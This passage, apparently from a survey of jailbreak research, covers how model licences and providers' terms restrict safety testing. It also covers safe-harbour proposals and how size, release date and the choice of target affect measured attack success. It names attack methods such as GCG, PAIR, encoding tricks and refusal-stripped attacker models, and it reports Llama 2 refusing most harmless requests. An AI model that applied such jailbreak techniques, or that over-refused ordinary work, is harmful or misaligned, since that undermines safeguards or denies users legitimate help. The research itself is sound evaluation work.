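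The MIT License and Apache 2.0 are open-source licences with few conditions. Under the MIT License, people may use, change, sell and redistribute the software if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, adds a patent licence and requires people who redistribute changed files to mark them. Neither has a clause on safety testing or on what users do with a model's outputs. Apache 2.0 therefore allows a tester to jailbreak gpt-oss, retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and publish the results and the altered weights, though criminal law still applies to what the tester publishes.

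Some developers write their own licences. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Kimi K2, keeps the MIT permission to use the software "without restriction". Its one addition, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI also requires a company that sells access to models to get a separate agreement before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months.

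The K3 licence gives testers almost as much freedom as MIT does. It expressly permits fine-tuning, and its only rule on conduct is that users obey the law. The revenue condition could still affect testers indirectly, because few can run a model of K3's size and the rest depend on hosting companies. So far it doesn't seem to have kept hosts away, since Willison found seven offering K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. A tester who uses a host must also follow the host's terms.

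Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is stricter. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission. Everyone else may modify and share the model but must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and the licence makes no exception for safety research. If a user breaches any term, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies based there get no rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. They may use somebody else's product built on these models but have no licence to run the weights.

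Meta has become more permissive about the use of outputs. The Llama 2 licence prohibited using them to improve any other large language model. The Llama 4 licence allows this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". For example, a team that trained its own model on refusals written by Llama 4 would have to rename that model before releasing it.

Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy or disable it. It would have to learn of a breach some other way and then go to court in California. Researchers are easier to identify than most users because they publish what they did under their own names. Even so, a lawsuit is slow and expensive, and it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights.

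### The terms of closed services

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, and this ban often covered breaking through guardrails. They concluded that these terms would prohibit independent research on defeating guardrails, whether or not it was red-teaming. As DeepSeek's terms show, a developer can release weights and still restrict what people do on its own API.

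More recent texts mostly support that conclusion, although they leave room for testing with permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They also allow customers to use the models for evaluation and benchmarking, but OpenAI doesn't explain how benchmarking differs from safety testing. A tester who sends 100 plainly harmful requests to count the refusals could reasonably call the work either. If the tester adds a jailbreak, the ban on circumventing safeguards clearly applies.

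Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization". It also prohibits using Claude to get around the guardrails of other services. A team that has Claude write jailbreaks for Gemini therefore risks losing its Anthropic account as well as its Google one.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit bypassing the service's protective measures and trying to extract the model's weights. Google lets developers lower some safety settings but tells them to do so only if necessary and appropriate. Davidson and colleagues found that Google's rules were spread over several documents, so testers may struggle to work out which ones apply to them.

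The rules on publishing test results are less clear. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives business customers ownership of outputs but forbids them to use outputs in ways that violate its policies, so a tester who owns a harmful answer may still not be allowed to publish it. Another clause, read literally, requires customers to get written permission before using OpenAI's name on their websites or in their media, which would cover many benchmark reports.

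All three companies restrict the use of outputs for training. Anthropic requires authorisation to train any AI model on them, and Google prohibits using its service to develop competing models. OpenAI prohibits using its models to produce training material for substitutes, and counts scores, labels and rankings as training material. This ban applies even to outputs first produced for an evaluation. A tester may use a GPT model to judge whether an open-weight model complied with harmful requests, but the open-weight model's developer might break OpenAI's rules by using those verdicts to train better refusals. OpenAI's earlier *Business Terms* expressly let customers train classifiers on outputs if they did not make the classifiers available to others. The current policy leaves such exceptions to the customer's agreement.

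| Terms | Safety testing | Publishing harmful outputs | Fine-tuning | Training other models on outputs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Allowed | No rule in the licence | Allowed | No rule in the licence | Lawsuit |
| Kimi K3 | Allowed within the law | Allowed within the law | Allowed | No specific rule | Lawsuit |
| Llama 4 | No exception to the use policy | Use policy applies | Allowed, subject to the use policy | Allowed, with a naming rule | Loss of licence, duty to delete, lawsuit |
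| OpenAI | Benchmarking allowed, unsolicited safety testing prohibited | Customer owns outputs but must follow policy | Only through OpenAI's service | Prohibited for substitute models | Suspension, damages |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaking needs authorisation | No general research exception | Only where Anthropic offers it | Needs authorisation | Warning, throttling, suspension, termination |
| Google (Gemini API) | Bypassing protections prohibited | Use of content that violates the terms prohibited | Only where Google offers it | Prohibited for competing models | Loss of access, legal action |

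A closed provider can enforce its terms much more easily than Meta can enforce a licence, because it sees the traffic and controls the account. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI may suspend a customer without notice where reasonably necessary. For most testers, losing the account is a more realistic threat than damages, though damages are also possible. The agreement normally excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, but not for a customer who bypasses safety measures. It also normally caps liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for wilful misconduct, and a lawyer might argue that a deliberate jailbreak qualifies.

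### The chilling effect

A researcher whose account is suspended loses access for every project that depends on it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether the system copied existing works. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

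Fear of suspension can change research even when no one is suspended. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who wait to see what others get away with, choose milder attacks than they think important, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers may also fear lawsuits. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against circumventing technical protections. Companies and others have threatened conventional security researchers with such lawsuits.

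The evidence for a chilling effect comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this kind of work. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people whom the rules deterred entirely. It therefore can't show how many studies never took place. They also report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the suspensions show that the risk is real.

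### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments to people who test their systems in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue. The company would treat the research as authorised access, waive the terms that prohibit it and, if somebody else sued the researcher, say publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account.

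In return, the researcher would test only systems within an agreed scope, avoid harming users or their privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company would not be the sole judge of whether the researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta had reserved that power in their safe harbours, which mainly covered conventional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts.

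The proposal's legal promise would be hard for a criminal to exploit by claiming to be a researcher, because protection would depend on what the person did, and a court could examine that afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would gain nothing from the promise. It also wouldn't protect anybody from criminal prosecution.

Protecting accounts is harder, because a provider has to decide whether to keep answering before it knows what the person intends. The paper suggests that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse traced to their API keys, or that companies could run a transparent appeals process for suspended researchers. Advance approval seems safer for tests involving biological weapons, because an appeal can't undo a dangerous answer the model has already given. However, it makes access harder for independent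 researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. It is still ambiguous, because OpenAI's current policy prohibits unsolicited safety testing and doesn't mention an exception for academics. The policy offers appeals and case-by-case exceptions for approved partners.

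Bug bounties give testers clearer permission, since the company invites the attack and pays for results. But the company chooses the target and the rules, and participants can miss flaws that outsiders find, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers. Researcher access programmes provide credits or deeper access to models, but in 2024 they often did not reply to applicants they rejected. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its programmes.

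Trusted-access schemes, such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, give approved users adjusted safeguards for legitimate work that the filters would otherwise block. A verified biologist can ask Claude more about viruses but doesn't get permission to jailbreak it. These accounts are also unsuitable for measuring what an ordinary customer could extract, because their safeguards differ.

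These arrangements help only certain people and projects, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy contains a general waiver for good-faith research. In 2026, nearly two years after the safe-harbour paper, Davidson and colleagues were still asking for one, in the form of a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research on sensitive subjects under ethical oversight.

### A key revoked during an audit

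In August 2026, OpenAI revoked the API key of an auditor who was testing another company's model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an independent evaluation of Moonshot's open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-4o took the same tests as a control, and another GPT model judged answers.

On 6 August, Agarwal sent OpenAI's models questions from WMDP-bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that tests knowledge relevant to biological weapons. More judging requests followed on 8 August. The key last worked shortly before 07:00 UTC that day, and a little over an hour later Agarwal found that OpenAI had revoked it for "prohibitive biological use". The logs contained no refused or shortened answers that Agarwal could attribute to the flag. OpenAI had apparently let the tests run and acted on the account afterwards.

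The only public account is Agarwal's, and a single case can't show how often this happens. It also doesn't show that OpenAI meant to punish an audit. To the provider, queries from a dangerous-biology benchmark look much like those of a person trying to learn dangerous biology, and an automated system may not be able to tell them apart. Under a pre-registration scheme of the kind Longpre and colleagues propose, OpenAI would have known that the queries were part of an evaluation.

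The case also shows that closed providers' rules can still apply when the target is open-weight. An auditor can avoid them by using an open-weight judge instead of a closed one, but changing the judge can change the attack success rate (ASR) a great deal.

### Government access and the withdrawal of June 2026

Government institutes can negotiate access that independent testers don't get. The UK's AISI tests some closed models with safeguards disabled. Such access lets government testers investigate questions about a model's underlying abilities that independent testers can't, but it also means outsiders can't repeat the tests. Governments can also get different terms as customers. Anthropic may tailor its use restrictions to an agency's public mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

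Governments can also cut off access to a target model. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a US government directive of 12 June 2026 barred only people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. If it had been able to check, American researchers could have continued testing Fable 5 while other researchers could not.

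Ordinary customers could use Fable 5 for three days, then had to wait 19 days for its return on 1 July. A team that had started a month-long study on 10 June would have lost most of the month and resumed on a service with different filters. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to what it called a "small group of trusted partners", so for the last days of June most independent testers could use neither company's newest flagship.

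The order did not affect existing copies of open-weight models. It may also have made some testers more hesitant to report what they find, since a jailbreak report from Amazon is said to have prompted the order. The severity scale that Anthropic has since drafted with other companies could reassure testers that reporting a minor flaw won't shut down a service they rely on.

### How the rules tilt published studies

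In 2024, Longpre and colleagues observed that most independent red-teaming focused on Meta's models, such as Llama 2, and OpenAI's, such as ChatGPT. They attributed Llama's popularity to its downloadable weights, which let researchers attack it locally without risking an account. Researchers chose OpenAI's models because they were capable, widely used and available through an API, and because enforcement was often lax. Both companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking, so enforcement seems to have mattered more than the rules themselves.

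Researchers prefer open weights partly to reduce legal risk, but also because they want to inspect a model's internal computations and know that it won't change during a study. Nobody has measured how much of the concentration on open-weight targets is due to contracts.

This makes the number of published jailbreaks a poor guide to which models are weakest. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed one are equally easy to break, and 30% of studies of each find a serious jailbreak. If 40 teams study the open-weight model and five study the closed one, they will find about 12 serious jailbreaks in the first and one or two in the second. A reader who compared only these counts would think the open-weight model was far weaker.

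The rules also affect which results on closed models reach the public. A team that fears losing its account has reason to avoid the most dangerous subjects, or to test a service whose provider rarely enforces its terms. Much of the evidence on those subjects therefore has to come from the provider, its invited testers and government institutes. The invited testers and institutes often have better access than independent researchers, but the provider usually helps decide what they test.

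## Model size and release date as explanations of robustness

A model's size and release date can affect how well it resists jailbreaks, but neither explains robustness in general. Size seems to help mainly when the developer has also put effort into safety training, and recent models resist old attacks much better than new ones.

### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every weight helps to compute every token, so one number describes the model's size. Many of the largest open-weight models instead use a mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, of which the router picks 16. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but only 104 billion are active for each token.

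The total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model determines how much memory it needs, because the machine has to hold every expert. The active parameter count determines how much computation each token takes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A developer can change one count without changing the other. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), this Korean model has 256 experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, which raised the total but left the active count at 33 billion. The size difference between two models can therefore depend on which count is used. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many total parameters as the dense Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 1.5 times as many active ones.

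Most closed developers do not publish the size of their models. Xu and colleagues tested ten targets, and none of the five closed ones had a disclosed size. Nearly all the evidence on size and robustness therefore comes from open-weight models. Attributing a closed model's robustness to its size means guessing both the size and its effect.

### Attack success within model families

Comparing models from one family is the fairest way to study size, since a developer usually trains them in similar ways. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test, found no correlation between size and robustness within six families that ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, which suggested that training mattered far more than size. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to resist one automated attack. That attack then succeeded on 5.9% of requests,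 compared with 30.2% for the larger Llama 2 13B.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) instead found a steep decline with size. Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The last column below subtracts every answer that was neither a clear refusal nor a clear success, on the harsh assumption that the judge wrongly counted them all as successes.

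| Model | How Pal ran it | ASR, plain requests | ASR, jailbreaks | ASR, jailbreaks, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Locally, compressed | 11.8% | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Locally, compressed | 8.8% | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Hosted | 1.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Locally, compressed | 16.0% | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Locally, compressed | 10.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
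| Llama 3.1 70B | Hosted | 3.4% | 17.4% | 15.3% |

After the subtraction, Qwen's ASR hardly changes between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 72 billion, where Pal also switched from compressed local copies to hosted models. The Llama results follow much the same pattern, but there the switch also coincides with a change of model generation. Pal acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of size from the effect of how the models were run. Running one model both ways would have helped to separate them.

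Comparing ASR increases in percentage points can mislead. The jailbreaks added 59 points to the ASR of the smallest Qwen model and only 10.8 to that of the largest. Log-odds, $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, give a fairer comparison, because the same change in log-odds is a smaller change in percentage points when the ASR starts near zero. The jailbreaks raised the log-odds by 2.9 for the smallest model and 2.1 for the largest. Over all twelve models, the small ones averaged slightly larger increases in log-odds than the large ones, but the difference almost disappears if the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes. Jailbreaks therefore don't seem to affect small models especially strongly, though these models already comply with more harmful requests without a jailbreak.

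Two of Pal's models don't fit the trend. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an ASR of 25.4%, less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B. Pal argues that this difference depends on how the judge scores incoherent answers, but after the subtraction Phi's ASR is 16.2%, still less than half of Llama's 36.4%. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, had an ASR of 41.0%. Interpolating between the two larger Qwen models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts an ASR of about 20% for Mixtral's 47 billion total parameters and about 41% for its 13 billion active parameters. The match with the active count may be a coincidence, since a different developer trained Mixtral.

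Other studies find that mid-sized models can be the least robust. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe answers from Gemma 3 models was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. *SSP-Bench* reports that a larger model gave an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content in full. *JailBound* (2026) also found a peak at 12 billion parameters for Gemma, and peaks at 14 billion for Qwen2.5 and 9 billion for Qwen3.5. Such a peak could arise if very small models cannot carry out some requests and very large ones refuse more reliably, but neither study establishes this.

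Many of these studies cover too few models to detect a moderate effect. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate across seven models. With that few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), post-training appeared to matter more than size, though only between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

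### Effort, safety training and capability

Size may have a clearer effect on how hard an attacker has to work. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an automated search that eventually succeeded against all 40 open-weight models tested, which ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The search needed an average of about 2 rounds for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 56 for the largest. The final ASR would therefore show no effect of size, but the ASR after ten rounds would probably show a large one. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in how long they let attacks run.

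Size might help by making safety training more efficient. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training, but they learn from fewer examples when trained on attacks. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data of this kind for a family of text classifiers. The computation needed to bring the ASR below 10% grew with model size $N$ roughly as $N^{0.60}$, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. Classifiers are much simpler targets than chat models, but if the pattern holds more widely, safety training takes less computation relative to a model's size as models grow.

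Parameter count is also a rough stand-in for capability, which Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured directly. They removed the refusals of 22 open-weight models and had these models write jailbreaks for 29 targets, including closed ones. For each of more than 600 pairs, they recorded the highest ASR that any of four attack methods achieved with up to 25 tries per request. Their median trend is

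$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) \approx 1.73\,\delta - 0.79, \qquad \delta = \text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)$$

where $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro. The best attackers scored about 0.62. Against a target that scores 0.40, the formula gives such an attacker an ASR of 68%. Against an equally capable target the ASR is 31%, and against one that scores 0.85 it is 5%.

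A target's ASR therefore depends partly on the model that writes the attacks. If a better open-weight model becomes available to attackers, the ASR of an unchanged target can rise. A test that used an older attacker model may make the target look safer than it now is.

Four early Llama models were far more robust than the trend predicts. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this came from intensive safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama releases follow the trend, so a developer's newer models can be less robust for their capability than its older ones.

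A few direct tests may predict a new model's robustness better than general facts about it, such as who developed it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) used data on 79 models to predict the ASR of held-out models. Combining a held-out model's answers to five test prompts with records of how other models had answered gave better predictions than averaging the ASR of the same developer's other models.

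### The quality of a jailbroken model's answers

A capable model with a lower ASR doesn't necessarily give an attacker less help. Suppose a small model complies with 50% of attacks and 40% of those answers are correct, while a large model complies with 20% and 90% of those answers are correct. The attacker gets a correct answer on 20% of attempts with the small model and 18% with the large one. The large model may also answer questions that the small one can't answer at all.

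Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, a loss called the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured losses of up to 91%, and the loss was no smaller in more capable versions of Llama 3.1. If that were generally true, developers of strong models could rely on complicated jailbreaks to degrade the answers.

Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that they can't. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. It measured the relative loss in accuracy, $(A_0 - A_J)/A_0$, where $A_0$ is the accuracy without a jailbreak and $A_J$ the accuracy with one. The average loss was 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that encoded the question, because the stronger models could decode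 messages that Haiku couldn't.

The two papers used different models and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, which lowers the measured loss. Their results cover only Claude. The loss was larger on tasks that required more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task. But under the strongest attack they tested, an automated search for text that evades Anthropic's classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy, so developers shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax as a safeguard.

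### Three effects of release date

A model's release date can affect its attack success rate (ASR) in three ways. A newer model may have had better safety training, its developer may have seen more published jailbreaks before training it, and the provider of a hosted model may have changed the service since release.

Robustness doesn't improve steadily from one release to the next, although better safety training is the usual explanation when a new model does well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak as successful only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

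| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewording guided by the target's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three models and had the highest ASR on both attacks run against all three. However, Franco tested it some months after the others and used a newer model to write the attacks. Since stronger attackers succeed more often, part of the increase may come from the newer attacker. Running that attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the increase does.

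Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 is also hard to interpret. Under repeated rewording, Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8, but the success rates among answered prompts were almost equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco tested both models through an API, so some of the missing answers could be due to Anthropic's filters rather than better refusal training.

The near-total failure of fixed disguises is consistent with developers preparing for published attacks, but they may not have fixed the underlying weakness. In *HarmBench*, training against one attack helped less against attacks that worked differently. Publication doesn't guarantee a fix either, since the old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After an open-weight release, exposure helps attackers, because people keep finding new jailbreaks while the downloaded weights stay the same.

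A change to a hosted service can look like better safety training or like the effect of exposure to known jailbreaks. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic deployed a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocked a known technique, but the model's name did not change. A tester could separate the three effects with three tests. Attacking the old and new models on the same day with jailbreaks that neither developer has seen would give the best indication of better safety training. Running old and new jailbreaks of similar strength on one model would show the effect of exposure. Repeating the same test on the same service months later would show whether the service had changed.

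A model's release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights later, by 27 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Kimi K3*. An API test from before that date and a test of the downloaded weights could therefore list different release dates for what Moonshot presented as one model.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

Providers of closed models may offer both dated snapshots, which refer to one version, and moving aliases, which point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Suppose a team tests an alias in March and finds an ASR of 12%, and a second team repeats the test in September and finds 4%. The second team may have tested a different model, and without a record of the version neither team can tell whether the first result was wrong. If both teams had used the same snapshot, they would have queried the same named version,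 although the provider could still have changed its filters.

A snapshot helps only until the provider retires it. Pal had to use Gemini 2.5 because Google had already withdrawn the whole 1.5 generation and planned to retire Gemini 2.0 Flash at the start of June 2026. Xu and colleagues targeted Gemini 2.0 Flash in a May 2026 paper, so others had only weeks to repeat that part of their work.

Retirement affects judges as well as targets. *HarmBench* trained an open judge partly because closed ones can change without warning or disappear within a year. Saved answers reduce the damage, as when Franco could apply a new panel of judges to the earlier Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 results without attacking either model again. But testing a new attack still requires access to the model.

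Hosts can drop open-weight models too. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, listed a removal date of 8 May 2026 for Mixtral 8x7B. But a tester with a copy of the weights can still run the model on another machine, so open-weight models are much better suited to studies that others should be able to repeat years later.

### The open-weight lag and the choice of a match

Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one also requires deciding how to match them. AISI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks on company networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. AISI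 says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them.

GLM-5.2, which its developer released in June 2026, shows how much the choice matters.

| Closed model to compare with GLM-5.2 | Release | Reason for the match | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Same month | Fable 5 is more capable on long software tasks |
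| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Similar results on short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 is four months older |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Similar results on long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 is almost seven months older and predates Anthropic's removal of prefill |

The developers of GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 could draw on much the same published research and known jailbreaks, but the models are not equally capable. In Kimi K3's model card, GLM-5.2 scores 46.2 and Fable 5 scores 70.0 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Their scores on graduate-level science questions are almost the same, at 91.2 and 92.6. If Fable 5 had a lower ASR, its greater capability could explain part of the gap.

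Matching models by capability reduces that problem but introduces a difference in age. Opus 4.6 is older, so its developer had four fewer months to learn from new attacks. The choice of capability test also affects which model is the match. Matching on long simulated attacks selects Opus 4.5, which has a different attack surface because Anthropic did not drop prefill until Opus 4.6.

Matching models by release date suits someone choosing between those available this month. Matching by capability is better for finding out whether open-weight developers train refusals as well as closed developers do, although the comparison still has to account for the closed model's filters. The lag of four to seven months that AISI found between open-weight and closed models isn't enough by itself to settle that question, because it measures skill at cyberattacks, not resistance to misuse. Safeguards hardly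 interfered with AISI's tests of the open-weight models, and the results give no reason to expect those models to match today's closed models on refusals within that time.

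## How evaluators choose which models to attack

Comparing open-weight and closed models fairly requires testing both, but most jailbreak studies choose their targets for other reasons. Researchers prefer models that they can run cheaply, inspect, compare with earlier papers and attack without losing an account, which leads them to choose small, rather old open-weight models. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, by contrast, covers only recent closed models.

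### Vicuna, Llama 2 and the lists of 2024

In 2023 and 2024, papers on new attacks focused on two families of small chat models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Meta had trained Llama 2 against several rounds of manual red-teaming. Academic researchers made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's models on conversations with closed models such as GPT-4.

Two benchmarks from early 2024 turned this habit into fixed lists of targets. *HarmBench* covered 18 attack methods and 33 targets, 24 open-weight and nine closed. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) used only four targets and 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench*, and suggested that anyone submitting a new attack include results for Vicuna and Llama 2 so that others could compare it directly with earlier attacks.

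| Attack in *JailbreakBench* | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular hand-written template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR: a second model rewrites the request after each refusal | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| GCG: a search for character strings that uses the weights | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| Optimised template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

A paper that tested the hand-written template only on Vicuna would have reported one of the best attacks of its time, but the template failed on every request to the other three models. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against the template because it was so popular.

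Llama 2 resisted attacks, but it also refused more than 60% of 100 harmless requests on the same topics, while Vicuna refused 9%. Vicuna resisted very little and Llama 2 refused a great deal, so neither of the two standard targets is a good stand-in for a current assistant.

### Why the same targets persist

Some attacks can't run on a closed model because they need its weights. GCG, the 2023 method for finding transferable strings, uses the weights to calculate how a small change in the prompt would affect the probability of a compliant answer. *HarmBench* leaves the results for GCG and similar methods blank for every closed model, and instead reports how well strings developed on open-weight models transferred. On Llama 2 7B, where both tests were possible, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests and the transferred strings on 19.7%. Readers can easily overlook the blank results when they look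 at an average, so a closed model can look more robust partly because it was tested with weaker attacks.

Studies of downloaded models cannot test what a provider adds to the weights, such as filters. *HarmBench* describes OpenAI's API as apparently unfiltered at the time. Claude and Gemini had filters that testers couldn't remove, so *HarmBench* could not directly measure how robust those models were without them.

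Small models take less compute to attack, which matters because attacks can require many queries. GCG needed about 256,000 for each request in *JailbreakBench*. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that earlier research on adversarial attacks used small models, whereas even the smallest language models in benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of attacks that sample many variations of a prompt, used only open-weight models of intermediate size. It attributes this choice to a lack of computing capacity for frontier models and to providers' terms that forbade the experiment.

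Results from a small model may not hold even for larger models in the same family. In *JailBound*, the average success rate was 15.6% against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 60.0% against the 14-billion-parameter one. A team that had the resources to test only one Qwen model might have reported either figure as typical.

Repeatability is the best argument for testing open-weight models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how reliable automated judges are, left out closed models because providers often update or withdraw them without notice. Submitting harmful queries had also led to frequent account suspensions, which could interrupt an experiment and bias its results. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) supports the concern about updates. It tested 16 attacks on several dated snapshots of OpenAI's models and found that success rates differed between snapshots of the same model,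 most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Undisclosed defences are another reason to avoid closed targets. *Position* (2025) partly blames them for what it sees as a lack of progress in research on attacks against language models. *Adversarial Alignment* gives the example of closed models that became resistant to the transferable strings of 2023 for reasons that outsiders can't determine. Being able to repeat an experiment on Vicuna makes the result easier to check, but it doesn't make the result apply to newer models.

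Researchers also keep old targets because earlier papers used them, and each paper that does so gives later researchers another reason to do the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) covers seven models chosen to represent recent jailbreak literature. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* already had 40 open-weight targets but added four commonly used ones, including Vicuna-7B, to compare its method with rival methods.

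Comparability with earlier work is a weaker reason to reuse a target model than it seems, because results also depend on the test set-up. *HarmBench* identified at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work. One neglected setting, the length of the answer the target generates, could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%.

Testing on old models can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Vicuna complied with 24% of unaltered harmful requests, according to the judge that assessed the content of the answers. Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B complied with none. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna, 4% of those to Qwen3-8B and none of those to Llama 2.

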